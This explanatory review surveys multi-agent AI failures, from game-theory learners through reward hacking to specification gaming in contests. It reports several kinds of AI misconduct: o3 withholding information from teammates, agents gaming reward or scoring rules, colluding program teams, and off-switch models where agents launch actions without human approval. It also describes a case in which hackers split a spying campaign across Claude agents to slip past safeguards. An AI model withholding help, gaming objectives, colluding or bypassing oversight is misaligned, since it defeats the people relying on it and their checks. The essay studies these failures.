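In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a memory of the previous round. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the last round. The payoffs were 0 for defecting alone, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating alone. The discount factor was 0.96.

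These conditions strongly favour cooperation. A player choosing once between grim trigger and always defecting would do better with grim trigger if there were even a 1 in 24 chance that the other player was using it. Cooperation is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant in that simplified game. But "naive" learners, each of which repeatedly adjusted its policy in whatever direction most increased its own reward, nearly always ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round.

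Foerster and colleagues attribute mutual defection to each learner treating the other as a fixed part of the environment. At the start of training, both policies are random, so the other agent's moves depend little on what the learner just did. Defecting then earns about one extra point per round, so both agents learn to defect before either has learned to reward cooperation.

Their alternative, called LOLA, has each agent take into account how its own policy will affect the other's next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that set the two policies, a naive agent tries to increase its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase its reward after the other agent has changed θ₂ by a small step Δθ₂:

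**V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇V₁**

Here ∇V₁ is the rate at which agent 1's reward changes with θ₂. Δθ₂ is the step that most improves agent 2's own reward, and its direction depends on θ₁. Agent 1 can therefore gain by answering defection with defection, because agent 2 then improves its own reward more by learning to cooperate.

Pairs of LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit for tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA pairs' average reward was −1.06 per round over 50 training runs. A separate test also paired LOLA agents with naive learners. Each cell of the table shows the row agent's average reward first.

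| | Column learns naively | Column uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Row learns naively** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **Row uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA is the better choice for either agent, whatever the other uses, so a designer who cares only about one agent's reward has a reason to adopt it. It also raises the reward of a naive partner. An agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA did slightly worse against a LOLA agent than another LOLA agent did.

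The main weakness of this version of LOLA is that it needs to know the other agent's exact policy. In a more complex game, agents collected coloured coins, and an agent lost two points whenever the other took a coin of its colour. Naive agents picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had full access to the other agent's policy, but only about 60% when they had to infer it from behaviour.

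### Private conventions in Hanabi

Agents with identical interests can also reach equilibria that work only with the partners they trained with. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners, but only 2.52 when paired with agents from separate training runs of the same method.

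Each run had invented its own code. In one pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as an instruction to play the second card. Both codes were part of very good equilibria, but they were useless together.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but separately trained agents have no way to agree on which, so they average 1/9 of a point, about 0.11. Strangers do better by choosing the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can single out, even though matching on it is the lowest-scoring of the matching equilibria.

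Other-play trains an agent with a partner for whom the game's interchangeable labels have been shuffled. In Hanabi these labels are the card colours, so a code that gives each colour an arbitrary meaning stops working. Other-play raised the score of separately trained agents playing together from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to predict which cards were playable. In games with 20 members of a board game club, the best other-play agent averaged 15.75 and a self-play agent averaged 9.15.

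Recent language models can avoid many private conventions without a special training method. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that would play well with independently written partners. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, earlier self-play agents scored 172 with their own partners and 36 with partners from other runs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196 in the same two tests. In Hanabi, its programs scored 20.55 with themselves and 19.50 with programs from other runs, while the best specialised methods score about 24 in both tests.

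The stated objective made a large difference. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between their scores with themselves and their scores with others. A self-play score doesn't measure how well a program plays with unfamiliar partners, and a better optimiser has more ways to exploit that omission.

### Language models that defect or withhold

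Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a group of its Claude models could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic doesn't report the payoffs, the number of rounds or the number of runs, so the agents may have missed a cooperative equilibrium, or there may have been none because they knew when the game would end.

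In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one per 20,000 requests. This resembles the narrow road in Pigou's example, because an agent that sends more requests may improve its own chances, but it also adds to the congestion for everyone else.

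Agents can reach poor results even when their interests do not conflict. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that needed information held by other agents. They were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue, and could request and send any amount of information for free. An agent's own revenue depended only on the tasks it submitted, so sending information did not affect it. A purely selfish agent would have been indifferent between sharing everything and sharing nothing, and both would have been equilibria.

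A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for information, sharing it and submitting its work. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks competently. When the system made the requests and o3 only answered them, o3 reached 15%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99%.

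The evidence that o3 was withholding information is fairly strong. About 39% of its private reasoning notes mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output.

The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests in the original setting, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests automatically. If withholding help had been its only problem, making more requests on its behalf should not have lowered its output so much. It may have had trouble processing the automatic requests because of their number or form.

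General capability did not predict performance across the eight models, but eight is too few to rule out a relationship. All of them date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best current models.

### A thousand agents and an arbitrary choice

Agents can converge even without payoffs. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, so that the group started evenly split. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not tell them to agree.

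For nearly every model, the probability of choosing an opinion followed the same curve:

**P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]**

Here *m* is the share of agents holding that opinion minus the share holding the other, and β (beta) measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group support an opinion, so *m* = 0.2. With β = 3.75, an agent chooses it with probability 0.82 and the majority grows. With β = 0.5, the probability is only 0.55 and the majority tends to shrink. The same equation describes a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

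A majority can sustain itself only if β is above 1. For the whole group to agree quickly, β must be at least about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For most models β fell as groups grew, which limited how large a group could be and still agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Direct evidence at that size is thin, with only one timed run of GPT-4 Turbo.

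The study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that individually aligned agents can reach "stable, collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". The experiment showed conformity but not misalignment, because neither option was better than the other. When the options were "yes" and "no", however, the models preferred "yes" strongly enough to disrupt the usual pattern of following the majority.

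### Copies and mixed groups

In the experiments by Yadav and colleagues and by De Marzo and colleagues, each group consisted of copies of one model. Anthropic argues that copies with similar instructions and information make similar choices, so if one agent makes a mistake, the others make it too. In a game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

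Similarity between the agents better explains when they defect than why. The agents in Leibo et al. and the naive learners in Foerster et al. had separate policies and still learned to attack or defect. If two agents always made the same move, a prisoner's dilemma could end only in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and both would do better to cooperate. Similarity could therefore support cooperation if the agents took it into account.

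In other games, the effect of similarity between agents is more predictable. It helps when agents need to match, as with the levers, but hurts in chicken or a crowded queue, where some agents need to give way and others do not. Identical agents then need random choices, assigned roles or a shared schedule to act differently.

Mixed groups can coordinate well when everyone has the same payoff. Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by different models. In both Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai, these pairs outscored the best earlier methods, whose agents were paired with partners from separate runs of the same method. The pairing of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best. But mixing models can also bring together incompatible habits, as with the drivers trained on American and Indian rules. A minority of AI agents may also sway a whole group's outcome, as in work described in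 the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025).

Success in games with shared payoffs does not show that different models would cooperate when each can gain by defecting. In the vending machine contests, which mixed models, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the price agreement it had proposed, while three newer models did not collude. When Foerster and colleagues paired a naive learner with an agent that used LOLA, both earned more than agents in all-naive pairs but less than agents in all-LOLA pairs.

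## What happens to unstated values when several agents optimise the same kind of objective?

An agent may use up something that its objective does not mention, or leave it alone. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when a single agent will use it up. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person can change the world only through a robot, whose objective covers only some of the attributes.

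Their example is a service that recommends online content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the service starts out with plenty of diversity and well-being:

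| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As optimisation continues, the stated objective keeps rising, but total utility rises only at first, then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

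Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective, and score more.

Reducing one attribute to increase another does no harm if the two are equally valuable and trade off one for one, because total utility stays the same. A second theorem gives the conditions for harm. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Optimising any fixed, incomplete objective then eventually pushes utility below any given level, regardless of the algorithm. Diminishing returns typically cause this, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less while the loss of well-being matters more. A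 weak optimiser may do no damage, since it may stop near the point where utility is highest.

### Can an incomplete objective be safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether there are incomplete objectives on which an agent can always safely improve its score. They compared a proxy reward, which the agent receives, with the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) where the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward.

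Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic, worth 1 point to the owner, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable. Any change that increases the proxy reward gains the owner at least 1 point from those two rooms and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so the owner's total never falls.

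However, the second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic with probability 1/2, and nothing otherwise, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. A proxy is unhackable over all policies, including random ones, only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward use different weights, some small change in behaviour will usually raise one sum and lower the other.

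The theorem does not imply that every incomplete objective leads to disaster, because a single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no real optimiser would move from one to the other. When the agent has only a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxies always exist. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test for proxies that are correlated with the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy. Under this test, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy.

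### What economists found first

In economics, the designer is a "principal" who delegates to an "agent", and the gap between their interests is a principal-agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes how AI researchers have adopted this framework.

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers with several tasks. One of their examples was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. If teachers must divide their attention between test preparation and encouraging curiosity, a larger bonus for scores leads them to put less effort into encouraging curiosity. The best contract may then be a fixed salary with no bonus.

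This solution depends on teachers being willing to do some of both without a bonus. A program that learns only from its reward has no such willingness. A language model may have some, since it learns from a great deal of human writing before anyone trains it to maximise a score.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that perfect specification is "routinely not possible", so designers should plan for a gap between the stated objective and what people want. Covering every case is too costly, and some relevant information arrives only later. People who sign incomplete contracts often expect to renegotiate them or have a court fill the gaps.

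Shared norms and laws also supply terms that a contract leaves out. A worker paid for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase, even though the contract does not mention vases. A robot rewarded in the same way has no reason to avoid the vase unless its designer has given it those norms by other means. Like the worker, a human sales manager told to maximise profit usually knows that the instruction does not permit fixing prices with a rival.

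### What more agents add

Manheim lists five ways in which optimisation can fail because of other agents:

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents' combined actions push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate | Two pricing bots on Amazon drove a biology book about flies above $23 million |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists spend so much effort competing for grants that research suffers |
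| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits the weak points in another's model of the world | Traders move a price to trick others into buying or selling |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent gives another false or selected evidence | Sellers post fake reviews |
| Goal co-option | One agent tampers with the system another runs on | An attacker changes the reward function |

The first two can happen without a hostile agent. The pricing bots, for example, followed simple rules based on each other's prices. If each bot sets its price at a fixed multiple of the other's, and the product of the two multiples is above 1, both prices keep rising.

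The fishing groups described earlier illustrate Manheim's threshold model. Suppose ten agents each have their own variable as their metric. The shared goal is worth the sum of the variables if that sum is at most 50. Above 50, the system breaks and the goal is worth minus the sum.

If ten agents each set their variable to 5, the sum is 50 and the goal is worth 50. If every agent then moves to 6, all ten metrics improve by 20%, but the sum rises to 60, above the threshold of 50, and the goal is worth −60. No agent could tell that the sum had passed the threshold, because each saw only its own variable.

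Testing the agents in a smaller group might not reveal the problem. Eight agents at 6 have a total of 48, which is under the safe limit of 50, but a ninth brings it to 54. The safe limit for each agent is 6.25 in a group of eight and 5 in a group of ten, so a designer cannot set a correct limit for one agent without knowing how many agents there will be.

The distance to the threshold is like an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, except that ten agents are using it up together. Even a designer who notices the damage may be unable to stop it alone. If two recommendation services share a community of users and one stops optimising at the point that is best for everyone, it gives up revenue while the other continues to reduce the community's well-being. Two well-meaning designers may then face a social dilemma that neither would face alone.

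### Delegation games

Agents can fail their principals, the people they work for, by pursuing the wrong goals or by working badly with each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these problems. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Their actions produce one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals.

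In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 points for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but loses 3 or 2 points respectively if the other car takes the same road. The cars' payoffs are therefore:

| | Car 2 takes autobahn | Car 2 takes beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

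The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they took different roads, they would average 4, but the car on the beachfront would get less than 3. If they took turns on the beachfront over many trips, each would average 4.

If the passengers' preferences match the cars' payoffs exactly, the cars have served their passengers, and the loss comes entirely from a lack of cooperation. But if the passenger in car 1 prefers the view from the beachfront, car 1 also has a control problem, because it takes the autobahn against its passenger's wishes. If car 1 took the beachfront route and car 2 stayed on the autobahn, the congestion would disappear too.

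Sourbut and colleagues measure four things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment:** how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- **Individual capability:** how close an agent comes to its best response, given what the others do.
- **Collective alignment:** how similar the agents' preferences are to each other.
- **Collective capability:** how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint outcome the agents manage to close.

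When the passengers share the cars' preferences and both cars take the autobahn, individual alignment and individual capability are both 1. Collective capability is 0 because the cars do no better than their only equilibrium, but it would rise to 1 if they took turns.

The loss can be far greater than in this example. Suppose two agents face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 101 for defecting alone, 100 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Perfectly faithful and rational agents both defect, so each principal gets 1 instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues proved that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst payoffs, even when the game has only one equilibrium.

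Making the agents' interests more similar does not always help either. In the economist Kaushik Basu's "traveller's dilemma", two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 less. If they name the same number, both receive it. If both name 100, each gets 100, but either could get 101 by naming 99 instead. A player can gain by undercutting in the same way at every number above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. The players' payoffs never differ by more than 4 points, yet each gets 2 instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove the general point with a family of games in which the agents' interests become almost identical while nearly all the possible welfare is lost.

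They also derived an upper limit on how much the principals can lose. It adds the losses from the agents' misalignment with their principals, their mistakes and their failure to cooperate, plus a correction for how the agents weigh different principals. The correction is needed because even agents that are perfectly aligned, make no mistakes and cooperate fully are only guaranteed to reach an outcome on the principals' Pareto frontier. If the agents maximise their combined payoff and one agent measures its payoff on a larger scale, the outcome favours that agent's principal. How to weigh the principals against each other is therefore another unstated value, which each agent's loyalty to its own principal does not settle.

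In simulations with randomly generated games, the principals did better when any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability in games with about ten outcomes, perhaps because coordination is easy in such small games. The simulations tested the mathematics and did not involve real AI systems.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

Human oversight might catch these failures. An AI agent is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In a simple model called the off-switch game, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would be good has a reason to wait, because the person will probably block a bad action and allow a good one.

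Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that this reason can disappear when there are two agents. They assume that the person sees the true value of each action but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose an agent believes its action is worth μ (mu) on average, with a standard deviation of σ (sigma), and β (beta) measures how erratic the person is. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a lone agent waits when

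**|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.**

With σ and β both 1, the agent waits if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside this range, it is confident enough to rely on its own judgement.

In the main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same company, and a manager can approve or block both. If only one campaign runs, the company earns that campaign's profit. If both run, they split the budget, and the company earns 40% of the first campaign's profit plus 60% of the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. The table shows what each agent expects the company to earn, with agent 1's expectation first.

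| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is certain not to run, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so both are individually corrigible. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers launching (0.41) to waiting (0.39). Agent 2 then prefers launching (0.10) to waiting (0.03) too. Launching both campaigns without approval is the only equilibrium without randomising, although each agent would expect more if both waited. Each agent launches because, if it waited, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

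The margins are tiny because 0.48 is just inside the range where a lone agent waits. But Agrawal and colleagues found similar failures with several other ways of combining the two agents' results. They also proved that the problem disappears if the company's profit is the sum of the two campaigns' profits. Neither agent's choice then affects what the other campaign adds, so an agent that would wait on its own still waits when there are two.

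Small departures from this condition can matter. Suppose running both campaigns brings in an extra 0.15. An agent that expects its own campaign to be worth 0.4 would wait if it were alone. If it knows the other campaign will run, it expects launching its own to add 0.55, which is outside the range, so it no longer waits.

An earlier version of the paper describes two countries whose AI systems detect a cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets 6, and if both act immediately, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. This is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one where both systems wait and one where both act. Waiting is better for a system that thinks the other is more than 1/3 likely to wait. That is less trust than the stag hunters needed, but a developer who assumes the worst about a rival may not have that much.

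The agents in these models don't communicate or learn, and they all choose at the same time. Letting them talk might help them agree to wait, but it might also help them deceive each other.

Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that many safety properties of individual agents do not carry over to groups. In one case, a hacking group had the AI model Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and pass them to other Claude agents, which got past safeguards that looked for harmful requests. As in the threshold model, the danger came from the combined actions, but here people had arranged the combination deliberately.

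### Is every failure a mistake in the objective?

Manheim quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who described specification gaming as "errors in specifying the objective, period" in a comment on Krakovna's list of examples. Manheim accepts that such failures currently look fixable, but expects them to get worse as systems become more complex and interact more. He argues that multi-agent failures arise because every agent has a simplified model of the world and of the other agents, so these failures can happen even when all the agents have good goals. He supports this with toy models and examples rather than experiments.

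Russell's description fits the content recommender and the cleaning robot, whose objectives left out things their owners cared about. It also fits a prisoner's dilemma in which one designer controls both agents but rewards each for its own payoff. It only partly fits the threshold model. An objective that included the total would have worked, but to write it, the designer would have needed to know about the threshold and the other agents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument limits how useful the description is even in these cases, since calling an omission an error suggests that a careful designer could have avoided it.

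Other failures occur even when the objective contains no error. The stag hunters share a payoff but hunt hare, and the two designers with separate interests have agents that defect. An agent fooled by fake reviews may also have a good objective but bad evidence.

The advertising agents are harder to classify. Both try to maximise the company's earnings, and any mistake they make is in their beliefs about the campaigns. But if the company also values being asked before a launch, the stated objective omits this, and Russell's description applies.

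The disagreement matters most for deciding who should fix a problem. If every designer's objective is correct, the designers need an agreement with each other or a rule that binds them all.

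## How have players won by the letter of the rules?

Contests leave good records of the gap between stated and intended objectives, because organisers publish the objective beforehand and often change the rules if someone wins in a way they dislike. The change shows what the organisers had wanted but left out of the original rules.

### Eurisko's fleets

In the early 1980s, the publisher of the science-fiction wargame Traveller ran a yearly tournament in which players designed fleets of warships and fought knockout battles with them. Each player had a trillion credits to spend and more than a hundred pages of rules to follow. Tactics mattered little once a battle began, so the better design usually won. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered fleets that his program Eurisko had designed, and won in 1981 and 1982.

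*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program started from a conventional fleet, changed it at random and simulated battles between the versions. It then turned the differences between winners and losers into rules of thumb that guided later changes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. Lenat looked over the results every morning and removed rules he thought were wrong. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, although the program had come up with all the unusual designs.

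The game's designers had calculated that the best fleet would have about 20 huge ships, and most players brought something similar. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the opponent's 20. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

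Some of Eurisko's designs depended on quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each one 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

In one simulation, a lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet because the enemy's weapons could not hit anything so small and agile. Eurisko made such a ship a standard part of its designs. The rules allowed repairs during a battle, so a losing fleet could leave this one ship at the front, repair the others behind it and start again as often as necessary. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who surrendered.

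Eurisko met the stated objective of winning under the published rules. The organisers had also expected fleets that resembled real navies and battles that ended. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, complained about ships that were impossible to hit and games that ran for 550 rounds without a result. His draft proposed dropping repairs and giving every shot at least a small chance of hitting. The draft does not mention Eurisko, and human players were finding some of the same weaknesses. A similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981.

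For 1982, the organisers banned repairs and several of Eurisko's designs. Lenat judged that the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of them, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not slow the whole fleet. Most ships in Eurisko's second winning fleet were fast and had no armour, the reverse of the first. According to Johnson, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won again, and he stopped competing.

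Lenat had a similar problem inside his own program, Eurisko, which scored each of its rules of thumb for usefulness. Johnson describes one rule whose score kept rising although it did nothing useful. The rule looked for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

### A team in a contest for individuals

In 2004, researchers recreated the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which tit for tat had won. Each program played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other program, and the one with the highest total score won. Axelrod had accepted one program from each researcher, but the new organisers invited people to enter several. They also added noise, so a program sometimes made a different move from the one it had chosen.

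A team from the University of Southampton used both changes. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain that their programs opened every game with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. Most of the programs were helpers. A helper that recognised its team's leader cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected. Helpers cooperated with each other and defected against strangers. Leaving aside the password and the noise, the points per round were:

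| Pairing | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and helper | 5 | 0 |
| Two helpers | 3 | 3 |
| Helper and a stranger who retaliates | 1 | 1 |
| Two strangers who cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The helpers raised their leader's score and lowered everyone else's. Over a 200-round game, a leader scored about 1,000 points against each helper, compared with 600 against an ordinary cooperative opponent. A stranger scored only about 200 against a helper.

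The sacrifice lowered the team's combined score, because a leader and a helper earned 5 points a round between them, while two cooperating programs would have earned 6. Princeton CITP's *Tit for Tat*, a blog post, notes that tit for tat apparently scored higher than the average Southampton program. A team that wanted the highest combined score should have entered only tit for tat, but the Southampton method won because only first place counted.

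Agoraphilia's *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) quotes a press report that the Southampton team entered 60 programs. The team's own paper lists four groups of 28, or 112 in all. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, who entered rival teams, also counts 112, just over half of the 223 entries. In the league without noise, the best Southampton program scored 117,057 points, and the best program from outside the team scored 100,611.

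*New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) described Southampton's win as a defeat for tit for tat, the long-term winner. But the Southampton program that won the noisy contest played tit for tat against programs it didn't recognize as teammates, so its advantage came from the teammates that helped it.

The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its agents had found a way to "collude", which broke no rule because the organisers had invited multiple entries. The scoring did not ensure that a program's score reflected its own strategy rather than the number of programs working for it. The organisers did have a limit in mind, however. When Slany and Kienreich submitted a team of more than 10,000 clones, the organisers admitted only one.

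In 2005, the organisers allowed at most 20 programs from each institution and added a league with one program per team. Southampton won the noisy contest again, by 5%, and Slany and Kienreich won the main noise-free contest with a leader and 20 helpers.

Slany and Kienreich noticed possible collusion even in the league for single programs, where two low-ranking programs seemed to let the winner exploit them after a particular run of moves. They concluded that this was probably a coincidence, because their own entry, which had no arrangement with the two programs, had benefited in the same way. They also argue that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding.

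Other researchers proposed repeating the tournament and removing the lowest scorers each time, so that helpers would drop out. Rogers and colleagues found that this fails when there is noise. A single accidental defection can make two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other, while team members ignore such errors and keep cooperating. In simulations with 18 rivals and four helpers, the helpers outscored every rival. When the program with the lowest overall score was removed after each round, teams of three or more won every time.

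### Hide-and-seek

Learning agents can find such loopholes without anyone planning them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. The hiders had some time to prepare before scoring began, and neither team earned points for using the objects.

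The hiders learned to block doorways and build shelters with boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, so the hiders began locking the ramps in place or taking them inside. The seekers then climbed a ramp onto a box and moved the box while standing on it, which the researchers called "box surfing". This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the floor. The hiders responded by locking every box before the seekers could reach it.

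Some hiders also exploited the physics simulation to push ramps through the arena walls, and some seekers used a ramp to launch themselves into the air. The researchers had to penalise agents for leaving the play area, because otherwise hiders sometimes left with a box and didn't return.

Here, an opponent closed one of the loopholes without help from the designers. Competition closes only loopholes that hurt a player who can respond. The seekers, for example, had a reason to stop the hiders from removing ramps, but perhaps no way to do it.

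### Agents that set each other's tasks

In some training methods, one agent creates the tasks that another has to solve. The designer wants tasks that are hard enough to teach something but still solvable. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, describes how this went wrong in a method called PAIRED.

PAIRED has three agents. Two of them, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt the same level, and the third generates the levels. The generator and the antagonist are rewarded for the gap

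**antagonist's score − protagonist's score,**

and the protagonist is rewarded for reducing it. An impossible level gives no gap, because both players fail. The generator should therefore look for levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot yet solve.

In a robotics version, the generator could change the resistance of a robot's joint during an attempt. It seemed to distinguish the two players, and it applied stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist. The reward did not require equal treatment, so this widened the gap between them, but the protagonist no longer faced the same test and training failed. The researchers never fully established how the generator told the players apart, though the antagonist may have helped by returning to positions that the generator could recognise.

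Language models can have similar problems when they train against themselves. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba et al., 2025) used one model as both a challenger that wrote tasks and a solver that answered them. The challenger was rewarded when the solver's answers scored badly. The exchange sometimes degenerated into meaningless tasks, and with one scoring model the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not code was useful. Kuba and colleagues then gave both roles an added reward for the quality of the whole exchange, so the game was no longer zero-sum and both roles lost if the exchange was nonsense.

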